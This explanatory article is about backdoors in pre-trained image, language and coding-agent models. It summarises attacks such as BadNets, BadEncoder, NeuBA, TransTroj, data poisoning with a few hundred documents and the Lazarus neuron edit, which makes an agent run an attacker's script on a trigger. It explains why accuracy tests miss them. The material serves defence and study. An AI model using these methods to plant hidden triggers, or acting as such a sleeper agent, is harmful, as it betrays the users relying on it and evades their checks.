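# Why task accuracy does not reveal backdoors in pre-trained models, and how such backdoors can be detected

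## What is a backdoor in a pre-trained model?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase, a date or an error message. On other inputs the model works as it should, or nearly so. Backdoors matter most to people who build on models that others have made, because they rarely see how those models were made. They usually check a downloaded model by measuring how well it performs the task they need.

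In a typical case, a company trains a neural network on a very large number of images. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The result is a pre-trained model, which one party trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. (A large, general one is called a foundation model.) The model in this example is an encoder, which turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. The company uploads the checkpoint, the file that stores the weights, to a public repository.

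A small firm then downloads the checkpoint for its downstream task, reading traffic signs. It has a few thousand labelled photographs, far too few to train such a model from scratch but enough to train a small classifier on the embeddings. It can also fine-tune the encoder, which means continuing to train it on those photographs. The firm keeps some photographs out of training, checks that the finished system labels them correctly, and deploys it.

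Now suppose the encoder has a backdoor whose trigger is a small yellow square. The attacker has also chosen an attack target, the output that triggered inputs should produce. In a finished classifier, the target would be a label such as "speed limit", but an encoder outputs embeddings, so its target would be an embedding like that of a speed limit sign. The backdoor works well if the model has both high clean accuracy (the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger) and a high attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants).

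### BadNets

The idea goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who also gave it a formal statement. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a network that meets two conditions:

- On the user's held-out data, its accuracy reaches whatever level the user demands. The attacker never sees this data.
- For every x with P(x) = 1, it outputs l(x), a label that the attacker prefers and that an honestly trained network would not have given.

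A backdoored network can be thought of as three networks. The first does the intended task, the second detects the trigger, and the third overrides the first's output when the trigger is present. A user would notice the last two if they were added separately, but Gu and colleagues showed that training can build all three functions into the weights of a standard network, so its architecture doesn't reveal the backdoor.

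The researchers first backdoored a network that reads handwritten digits, using one or a few bright pixels in a corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a clean network, and assigned the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. The researchers then backdoored a network that classifies photographs of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. This network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

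When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which the averages hid. A user who checked each class separately, and had a network without the backdoor to compare with, might have noticed the drop.

The last experiment is closest to the firm's situation in the example. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US signs and retrained it to read Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish photographs. It scored 74.9% on ordinary signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean US one. When the trigger was present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The backdoor therefore survived retraining in a weakened form, still causing mistakes but far from always. Later attacks such as BadEncoder target the encoder directly.

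### What a backdoor is not

Ordinary errors are unintentional. The network without a backdoor described above misread about one US sign in ten, and a test on ordinary signs counts those mistakes.

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a model without a backdoor gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe these as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to find a weakness the model already has, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses the trigger and modifies the model to respond to it. The two can look alike in a model's behavior, since researchers have found single alterations that make a model without a backdoor misclassify many different images. Anyone who finds such a pattern with a scanner therefore has to determine whether it is a planted trigger or a weakness the model already had.

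A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It too exploits a weakness that nobody put there on purpose. Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap, because an attacker can plant a backdoor that switches off the model's refusals.

A model with a backdoor in its weights has, according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), "learned a conditional instruction" to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears. Another name for such a model is a sleeper agent. Security staff also use "backdoor" for malicious code that lets an intruder into a computer, but a backdoor in a model's weights involves no such code, so a virus scanner that looks for harmful code in the file will not find it.

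### Who can plant one

The original developer can insert a backdoor most easily, because whoever runs the training controls all of it. A contractor hired to train the model has the same control. In one of the two scenarios in *BadNets*, a customer sends data and a network design to a cloud service, which returns the trained weights.

Someone can plant a backdoor by altering a published model and republishing it, without having taken part in the original training. Many downloaded models are altered copies. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) notes that people who run AI agents on their own hardware often use a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub instead of the original release. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, treats these community versions as a supply-chain risk that conventional software auditing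 handles badly.

Checks on where a model file came from can be weak. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without a hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular repository of pre-trained models in 2017. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets users confirm that a file is the one its author uploaded. Another popular model, with 49 stars and 24 comments, had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the comments mentioned it. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a malicious swap would have produced the same mismatch.

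A third way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker never touches the model, and the developer may be honest. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested such attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It covered poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned environments from which agents collect training examples, as well as base models that already contained a backdoor. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success.

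Finally, an attacker can edit the weights directly, with little or no training. This requires write access to the checkpoint before deployment. An insider has this access, and an outsider can get it by stealing an account or compromising the systems that build and store the model.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Developers train language models on text from the public web, which strangers can write to. For some years, people assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text to plant a backdoor. This would become less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more text.

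Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and each trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

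The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as with gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

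Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in further tests. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data in the second test from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Strings that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor, so a tester who tried a similar string would learn little.

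Making a model output gibberish is far from a useful attack, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) partly fills that gap. It poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned them into command-line agents through a clean process. With the trigger present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the 0.00016% above, though the attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%. It is therefore too early to assume that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour an attacker might want.

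### What is at stake in coding agents

Whereas a backdoored sign reader gives a wrong label, a backdoored coding agent can take actions on a computer, because its output includes commands that the computer carries out. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code.

Zeng and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be added to a checkpoint by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network. Their method, Lazarus, chooses neurons that are almost always inactive. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer. The edited model wrote out the planted command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never did so in the ordinary sessions they checked.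 The method worked less well on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, where the rate was 51% when they fitted the edit on 23 example sessions and 83.7% when they used about 2,400.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an edited agent worked normally for three turns while repairing a web server. The server then returned a connection error, which triggered the agent to download an external script and run it with full administrator rights inside the test machine. The user had typed nothing unusual. Benchmarks gave only a faint sign of trouble. The Qwen models' pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, fell from 46.59% before the edit to 42.05% after it, and someone who saw only the second figure would have no reason to find it odd.

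The success rates count how often a model writes out a short, harmless test command, and a complete attack could fail at later steps. *Kerkoporta*, which planted its backdoor by training, found coding agents harder to compromise than chat models, though it expects this difficulty to diminish. Lazarus suggests that much of the difficulty is already gone when the attacker can write to the checkpoint and only needs the model to produce a short fixed command. Attackers may not need much expertise either, since Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the core idea on its own.

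### Has anyone done this outside the laboratory?

Researchers built all the backdoored models described so far as demonstrations. Neither these studies nor the related security reporting documents anyone releasing deliberately backdoored weights and using them against real users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that statement covers only one technique.

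The documented attacks on AI software from the same weeks used ordinary malicious code. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents stole cloud credentials as soon as Python started. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a fake add-on for programmers that gave attackers lasting access to their machines. Neither attack required changing a model's weights, so the second was a backdoor only in the software sense.

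Attackers may see little need for backdoored weights while simpler methods work, or cases may exist that nobody has noticed. Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, points out that the most successful operations never become public, since victims dislike admitting to them and attackers have no reason to advertise. This applies well to a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger appears. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the models in circulation are free of backdoors.

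### What the defender has to work with

How much a user can find out about a model depends on their access to it. A customer who rents a model over the internet has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who downloads the checkpoint has white-box access and can also read the weights and the internal activations, the values that the neurons take while the model processes an input. They can then calculate which input patterns would push the model towards a suspicious output, instead of guessing, and look for oddities in the weights.

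Many methods also need clean data, meaning inputs that the defender trusts to be free of triggers, as a sample of normal behaviour. The traffic sign firm can use its own photographs. Clean data is harder to provide for a general language model, because no sample covers all the inputs the model will receive.

A reference model is a trusted clean model from the same family as the suspect model, used for comparison. The best reference is the original release, and Pogorelec quotes the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection of edits like those of Lazarus requires it. Comparing the suspect model with the original can reveal that a republisher or an insider altered a good model. If the developer planted the backdoor, or trained on poisoned text without knowing it, the comparison won't reveal the backdoor because the original contains it too.

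If a backdoor comes from poisoned text, a defender could look for that text in the training data. Souly and colleagues think this gives the defender an advantage, since the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the data afterwards. But their largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, and it is hard to find 250 documents in that much text without knowing what to look for. Developers who publish a model's weights usually don't release the training data, so hardly any downstream users can search it.

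## Why does a backdoored model pass the accuracy test?

A user who cannot search the training data can still test the model on labelled examples from their own task. A backdoored model tends to pass this test because the examples almost never contain the trigger, and the attacker has trained the model to do well on inputs without the trigger.

### The arithmetic of a test set

Suppose the traffic sign firm could test its backdoored model alongside a clean twin, the model it would have had if nobody had planted the backdoor. Let q be the share of test photographs that contain the trigger, and let d be the share of the remaining photographs that the two models classify differently.

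The two accuracies can differ only because of photographs on which the answers differ. At worst, the models disagree on every triggered photograph, which accounts for a share q of the test, and on a share d of the rest, which accounts for (1 − q)d. Therefore:

difference in accuracy ≤ q + (1 − q)d

The attack success rate does not appear in this formula. Triggered photographs can change the accuracy by at most q, even if the backdoor works on every one of them.

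If a rare trigger appears in one input in a million (q = 0.000001), the probability that a test of 10,000 inputs includes it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^10,000, or about 1%. The firm would need about three million labelled photographs to raise that probability to 95%. Even if a triggered photograph appeared among the 10,000, it would add only one wrong answer to the roughly 1,000 that a model with 90% accuracy already makes.

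One in a million is only an illustration, and for many triggers the true share is lower. A white square of a fixed size in a fixed corner may never occur in an ordinary photograph. If the trigger is a future date, q is zero in any test the firm runs today. The attacker can still add the trigger to an input whenever they like once the model is in use.

When q is close to zero, the difference in accuracy depends on d, but even a large d may not produce a noticeable difference. If both models get a photograph wrong in different ways, their disagreement doesn't affect either model's accuracy. If each model is right on some photographs that the other gets wrong, the effects of those disagreements partly cancel.

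Even models without backdoors can have similar accuracy and still make different predictions on many inputs. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same network ten times on the same data, varying only random factors such as the starting weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between runs, but two runs gave different predictions for an average of 15.22% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy was about 94% and the runs disagreed on 5.72%. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) also found that similar accuracy does not imply similar models. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike on ordinary inputs,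 and no evidence about how they behave on inputs the test doesn't include.

### An attacker who trains for the test

An attacker can train the model to keep d small rather than rely on cancellation. Researchers often include a small d in the definition of a backdoor attack. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), for example, requires the loss of clean accuracy to be small enough to go unnoticed on the downstream task. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses clean accuracy to measure how stealthy an attack is. A competent attacker has therefore already checked the accuracy that reassures a user.

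*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attack on image encoders that starts with a clean encoder f and trains a modified copy f′. The training uses unlabelled images and a reference image r from the target class, such as a photograph of a truck. Here x ⊕ e is an ordinary image x with the trigger e added, and the function s measures how similar two embeddings are.

Training minimises a loss, a number that is lower the better the model does what the trainer wants. With one target class and one reference image, BadEncoder's loss has these terms:

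- L₀ = −average of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)). This falls as the embeddings of triggered images move closer to the embedding of the truck.
- L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r)). This falls as the truck's embedding moves closer to the one that the clean encoder produces. It makes a classifier built on the encoder more likely to label the reference image correctly.
- L₂ = −average of s(f′(x), f(x)). This is the utility term, which falls as ordinary images get embeddings closer to those from the clean encoder.

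The total loss is L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. L₂ in effect penalizes d. If the two encoders produce nearly the same embeddings for ordinary images, classifiers built on them will usually give the same answers.

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn to see what it contributed. They built classifiers for STL10, a set of images in ten classes, with "truck" as the target:

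| Training of the encoder | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without L₀ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without L₁ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Without L₂ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

A classifier built on the clean encoder was 76.14% accurate. Dropping the utility term, L₂, therefore lowered accuracy by about 26 points, which any user would notice. It also ruined the attack, even though L₂ does not involve triggered images. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the classifier becoming so inaccurate that it misclassified the reference truck. The encoder still gave triggered images features similar to the truck's, but the classifier no longer labeled those features as a truck. At least in this design, the attacker needs good accuracy both to hide the backdoor and to make it work.

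The attacker can preserve accuracy without seeing the user's data. In one test, Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food as the unlabelled images, although neither the encoder's original training data nor the downstream task was related to food. The STL10 classifier still reached 75.99% accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 98.15% of triggered images.

Other attacks follow the same plan. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), a later attack on image encoders, also includes a utility term. For language models, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an objective that adds a loss on clean prompts to a weighted loss on triggered ones. An attacker who only poisons the training data can't choose the loss, but ordinary training has the same effect. The developer minimises mistakes over the whole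 dataset, so the model learns the correct answers to the clean examples along with the attacker's answers to the poisoned ones.

### Why one model can do both

A model can learn the attacker's answers without getting worse at the user's task. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses when this is possible. In its setting, an attacker adds the same trigger to a share ρ of the training examples and gives them all the target label. One can picture each input as a point in space and the trigger as an arrow that moves the point.

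For a sufficiently large trigger, they proved that the poisoned model's expected error on clean inputs is at most

r/(1 − ρ) + C(h/(1 − ρ))^α

Here r is the model's expected error on the poisoned mixture of data, and C and α are constants that depend on how one measures error. The probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction, is h. For many learning methods, r shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. The term with h does not shrink, because it reflects how much the triggered inputs overlap with ordinary ones.

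For a trigger of a given size, the attacker does best by choosing the direction in which clean inputs vary least. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, even a very small trigger can work in theory. High-dimensional data such as images often have such directions. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) also concludes that preserving clean behaviour pushes triggered inputs into regions where clean data are rare.

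A trigger that moves inputs away from the clean data affects both parts of the accuracy bound. It makes d easier to keep small, and it makes q small in a test set of ordinary inputs. The best triggers for the attacker are therefore the ones a random test is least likely to include.

The theory assumes a fixed trigger and simplified data, so it can't give exact figures for a large network. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the brightness of a trigger patch on handwritten digits. With a brightness of 3 on a scale up to 255, the network was 89% accurate on ordinary digits and gave the attacker's label to 91% of triggered ones. With a brightness of 30, both figures were 99%. Images with the faint trigger were harder to tell from ordinary ones, which lowered accuracy enough that a user might notice.

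### How accurate the backdoored encoders were

In their main STL10 experiment, Jia and colleagues trained the same kind of small classifier on a clean encoder and on its backdoored copy, then tested both on 8,000 ordinary images. The classifier on the clean encoder was 76.14% accurate, and the one on the backdoored encoder was 76.18% accurate. When a white square was added to the corner of the test images, the classifier on the backdoored encoder labelled 99.73% of them "truck". The classifier on the clean encoder did so for 10.38%, which is close to chance for ten classes.

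The 0.04-point difference in favour of the backdoored encoder amounts to three images out of 8,000. An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error, or typical random variation, of √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.76 × 0.24/8,000), or 0.48 points, about 38 images. Testing both classifiers on the same images can reduce the random variation in the difference between them, but not enough to matter. If exactly one of them were right on 400 of the images, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20 images.

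On another task, SVHN, the backdoored encoder led to much higher accuracy than the clean one. The classifier has to read one digit in a street photograph of a house number. It reached 58.50% accuracy with the clean encoder and 69.32% with a backdoored copy targeting this task. The test set has 26,032 images, so the standard error is only about 0.3 points, and sampling error can't explain a gain of almost 11 points. A user choosing between the two encoders by accuracy would pick the backdoored one, even though the classifier built on it gave the attacker's label to 99.14% of triggered images.

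Jia and colleagues suspect that the SVHN data explains the gain in accuracy. Many SVHN images include distracting digits beside the one the classifier has to read, and the extra training that planted the backdoor may also have taught the encoder more useful features. In line with this, accuracy on SVHN rose with the number of unlabelled images used in that training. The clean encoder was poor at this task, which left a lot of room for improvement, so the gain is no reason to expect backdoors to improve accuracy in general.

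The researchers then attacked two encoders that Google and OpenAI had released. Google had trained its encoder on ImageNet, and OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP also has a text encoder, so users can build a "zero-shot" classifier without training on any labelled images. The classifier compares an image's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a truck" and chooses the closest match.

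| Encoder and task | Accuracy with clean encoder | Accuracy with backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 98.93% |
| Google, STL10 | 95.66% | 95.68% | 99.99% |
| Google, SVHN | 72.55% | 73.77% | 99.93% |
| CLIP with trained classifier, traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 99.33% |
| CLIP with trained classifier, STL10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 99.81% |
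| CLIP with trained classifier, SVHN | 70.60% | 70.27% | 99.99% |
| CLIP zero-shot, traffic signs | 29.83% | 29.84% | 99.82% |
| CLIP zero-shot, STL10 | 94.60% | 92.80% | 99.96% |
| CLIP zero-shot, SVHN | 11.73% | 11.16% | 100.00% |

The largest loss was on zero-shot STL10, where accuracy fell by 1.8 points, from 94.60% to 92.80%. That is 144 more mistakes on 8,000 images and about six times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Zero-shot classifiers are probably more prone to such losses because the attack changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so any shift in an image's embedding can bring it closer to the wrong phrase. A classifier trained on the backdoored encoder's embeddings can compensate for small shifts.

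Backdoored language models can also remain accurate. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports that five backdoored language models, fine-tuned on classification tasks, stayed accurate enough that accuracy was hard to use as a sign of a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model learns to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but a backdoored version agrees with the user whenever a certain phrase comes before the question. Its accuracy without the phrase stays near 88%, and a tester would have to guess the phrase to discover the change.

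### The missing clean twin

Jia and colleagues could see the 1.8-point loss only because they had both the clean and backdoored versions of the encoder. Researchers who study backdoors normally have both. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for instance, compares each backdoored model with its clean counterpart under identical conditions. Someone who has only the backdoored encoder sees a score of 92.80%, which looks good.

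According to Gu and colleagues, a user may base the required accuracy on the needs of the task, a contract with the supplier or a simpler model trained in-house. Comparing the model's score with this requirement can show whether the model is good enough to use, but not how it would have scored without the backdoor. A requirement based on a simpler model is especially easy to meet, since users download large pre-trained models in the hope of doing better.

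If a model scores slightly lower than others of the same kind, that does not prove that it has a backdoor, because accuracy varies by chance between training runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

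Jordan also found that most of this variation came from the limited size of the test set. The quarter of networks that did best on half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. With a large enough test and many clean models trained in exactly the same way, a user could detect even a modest drop. But a downstream user rarely has even one such model, and couldn't afford to train many.

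Models from different developers also differ by more than the random seed. Jia and colleagues varied ordinary settings, some for the encoder and some for the classifier that the user trains. These included training length and the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. The accuracy of clean STL10 classifiers ranged from 73.41% to 77.39%. A user whose classifier scored 74% could not tell from that alone whether the encoder had a backdoor, its developer had chosen a worse learning rate, or the classifier needed more tuning.

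Accuracy is more useful for checking an altered copy of a public model such as CLIP, because the user can download the original and test both. If the copy should be identical, comparing hashes is simpler and stricter. If someone has compressed or fine-tuned it, a small change in accuracy is normal and doesn't show what else they did. The lower benchmark scores of the edited Qwen models are ambiguous for the same reason. A user who relied on a fall in accuracy to reveal a backdoor would have had no warning on SVHN.

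### Common words and everyday objects

Accuracy is a better test when the trigger is common in ordinary inputs, because q is then no longer tiny. Suppose the trigger is jeans, which appear in 5% of a user's test photographs. If the model gets 90% of the other photographs right and all of those with jeans wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. The user still has no clean twin for comparison, but the mistakes caused by the backdoor all involve jeans and most have the same wrong label, so someone looking through the errors could notice the pattern.

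In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public image collections, for possible triggers among objects that often appear alongside many others. Jeans are one example, appearing in Open Images with skateboards, guitars, motorcycles, scarves and high heels. The researchers could train a backdoored network by changing the labels on such photographs, without editing any pictures.

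Reported clean accuracy can overstate how well a backdoor triggered by a common object, such as jeans, would survive a user's test. Wenger and colleagues measured clean accuracy on photographs without the trigger object, as the definition requires. A user's own photographs would include jeans wherever people happened to wear them, so the model could score much lower. A developer who trained on a poisoned dataset and held back part of it for testing might still miss the backdoor, because the held-back photographs could also have the attacker's labels. The test would then count the backdoored answers as correct.

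Whether a physical trigger appears in the test data also depends on where the data come from. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers. If sunglasses were a trigger for a face recognition system, testing it on outdoor summer photographs might expose the backdoor, but passport photographs would probably contain no sunglasses.

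A text trigger made of common words can be easy to set off by accident and still barely change the test score. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The backdoored model's accuracy was 93.41%, compared with 93.46% for a clean model, and the full sentence activated the backdoor in 95.97% of cases.

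Parts of the sentence often activated the backdoor too. "I have watched this movie with my friends" did so in 94.41% of cases, a version that mentioned only last weekend in 92.65%, and one that mentioned only the cinema in 39.59%. People write such things in real reviews, so ordinary users could set off the backdoor and complain about the results. But Yang and colleagues point out that a test set may contain very few examples of a phrase common in daily life, which would explain why accuracy barely changed.

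An attacker can also make accidental discovery less likely. Yang and colleagues trained models to respond only when several chosen words appeared together and to ignore incomplete combinations. Each word could be common on its own, but the full combination was rare, so q was again small.

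## Does the backdoor survive when the user trains the model further?

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model before deploying it, which changes the weights that hold the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes erases the backdoor, since neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. But clean data almost never contains the trigger, so the training may do little to change the model's response to it.

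The backdoor remains intact if the user freezes the encoder and trains only a classifier on its embeddings. BadEncoder achieved its high success rates in this setting. Fine-tuning the encoder as well is more likely to weaken or remove the backdoor.

### What one training step does to a backdoor

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out when fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. Let T be the model's loss on the user's task. Let B be its loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the model gives the attacker's answer. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short way against ∇T, and the learning rate η sets how far. To a first approximation, the step changes B by

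−η (∇B · ∇T)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, B rises and the backdoor gets weaker. If it is positive, the user's training strengthens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the step hardly affects the backdoor.

A rare trigger word helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning. A language model stores a separate embedding for each word or piece of a word, and fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of words that don't appear in the user's data. A common trigger such as "the" would appear in the data with correct labels, so fine-tuning would probably overwrite the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label.

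### An attacker who knows something about the task

Kurita and colleagues attacked BERT, a Google language model that users often fine-tune to classify text. They used short, meaningless strings as triggers and designed the attack to avoid a negative sum in the formula above. In some tests they had the user's own training data, and in others only data for a similar task, such as longer film reviews from another website.

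The table shows results for the paper's strongest attack after the user fine-tuned all the weights on clean data. Sentiment is scored by accuracy and the other two tasks by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

| User's task | Data the attacker had | Attack success rate | Score with backdoor | Score of clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The user's | 100% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
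| Sentiment | Other film reviews | 100% | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Toxic comments | The user's | 100% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxic comments | Other comments | 96.7% | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Spam | The user's | 57.8% | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Spam | Other emails | 60.5% | 68.8 | 99.0 |

For sentiment and toxic comments, the attacker did nearly as well without the user's data as with it. For spam, the attack worked less often, and without the user's data it lowered the score by 30 points, which any user would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain such strong and often repeated signs of spam that a trigger cannot easily outweigh them.

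The trigger can be a meaningful word. When the triggers were the names of five technology companies, the model classified every negative review that mentioned one as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92%.

### An attacker who does not know the task

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA, an attack that removes the need to know the user's task. It ties each trigger to a fixed embedding instead of a label. Any classifier the user adds then receives nearly the same embedding for every input with that trigger, so it gives them all the same label. The attacker can't predict which label, because that depends partly on the classifier's random starting weights. NeuBA therefore plants six triggers with very different embeddings, so that each label is likely to have at least one trigger that leads to it.

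The researchers fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify sentiment, toxicity and spam. They also fine-tuned two image models, VGGNet and ViT, to sort waste, tell cats from dogs and distinguish two traffic signs. The attack succeeded on 91.9% to 100% of triggered texts and on all triggered images. On clean inputs, the backdoored models scored within 0.4 points of clean models. The attack success rates are somewhat inflated because every task had only two classes and the researchers reported the best result for each label.

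In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) tried to make the model give any wrong answer instead of a particular one. They trained BERT to produce wrong representations of sentences containing a trigger, then fine-tuned it for ten language tasks. Scores on clean inputs mostly fell by about 1% or less. The largest drop, from 65.70 to 60.65, was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With a trigger present, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.20% to 51.26%, about what guessing would achieve. The score for finding names in text fell from 87.95 to 40.94, and the score for answering questions fell from 74.95 to 60.94.

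A variant of BadPre that taught the model to replace words with their opposites had almost no effect after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so the model's representation of the sentence may hardly change.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, tried to make the user's clean data preserve the backdoor. Their attack, TransTroj, uses a faint change to every pixel as its trigger. The researchers choose the change so that even a clean encoder f gives triggered images embeddings somewhat like those of the target class, for example dogs. They then train a backdoored encoder f′ to make the resemblance much closer. With x ⊕ e again for an image with the trigger, y for an image of the target class and s for similarity, they want both

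s(f(x ⊕ e), f(y)) > ε₁ and s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(y)) > ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are thresholds. They call this embedding indistinguishability. When a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean photographs of dogs, the training that keeps dogs recognisable should also help to preserve the response to the trigger.

The table shows the range of attack success rates for TransTroj, BadEncoder and NeuBA across six image tasks, after all the weights were fine-tuned for 20 passes through the user's data.

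| Encoder | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1–81% | 3–14% | 99–100% |
| VGG-11 | 4–75% | 49–64% | 91–100% |
| ViT-B/16 | under 1% | 56–82% | 99–100% |

BadEncoder's near-perfect results with a frozen encoder are therefore weak evidence of what happens when the user trains the encoder too. However, the comparison may be unfair to the older attacks. BadEncoder was designed for encoders trained without labels, but the encoders in the comparison were trained on labelled images. The researchers also had to extend NeuBA from two classes to many.

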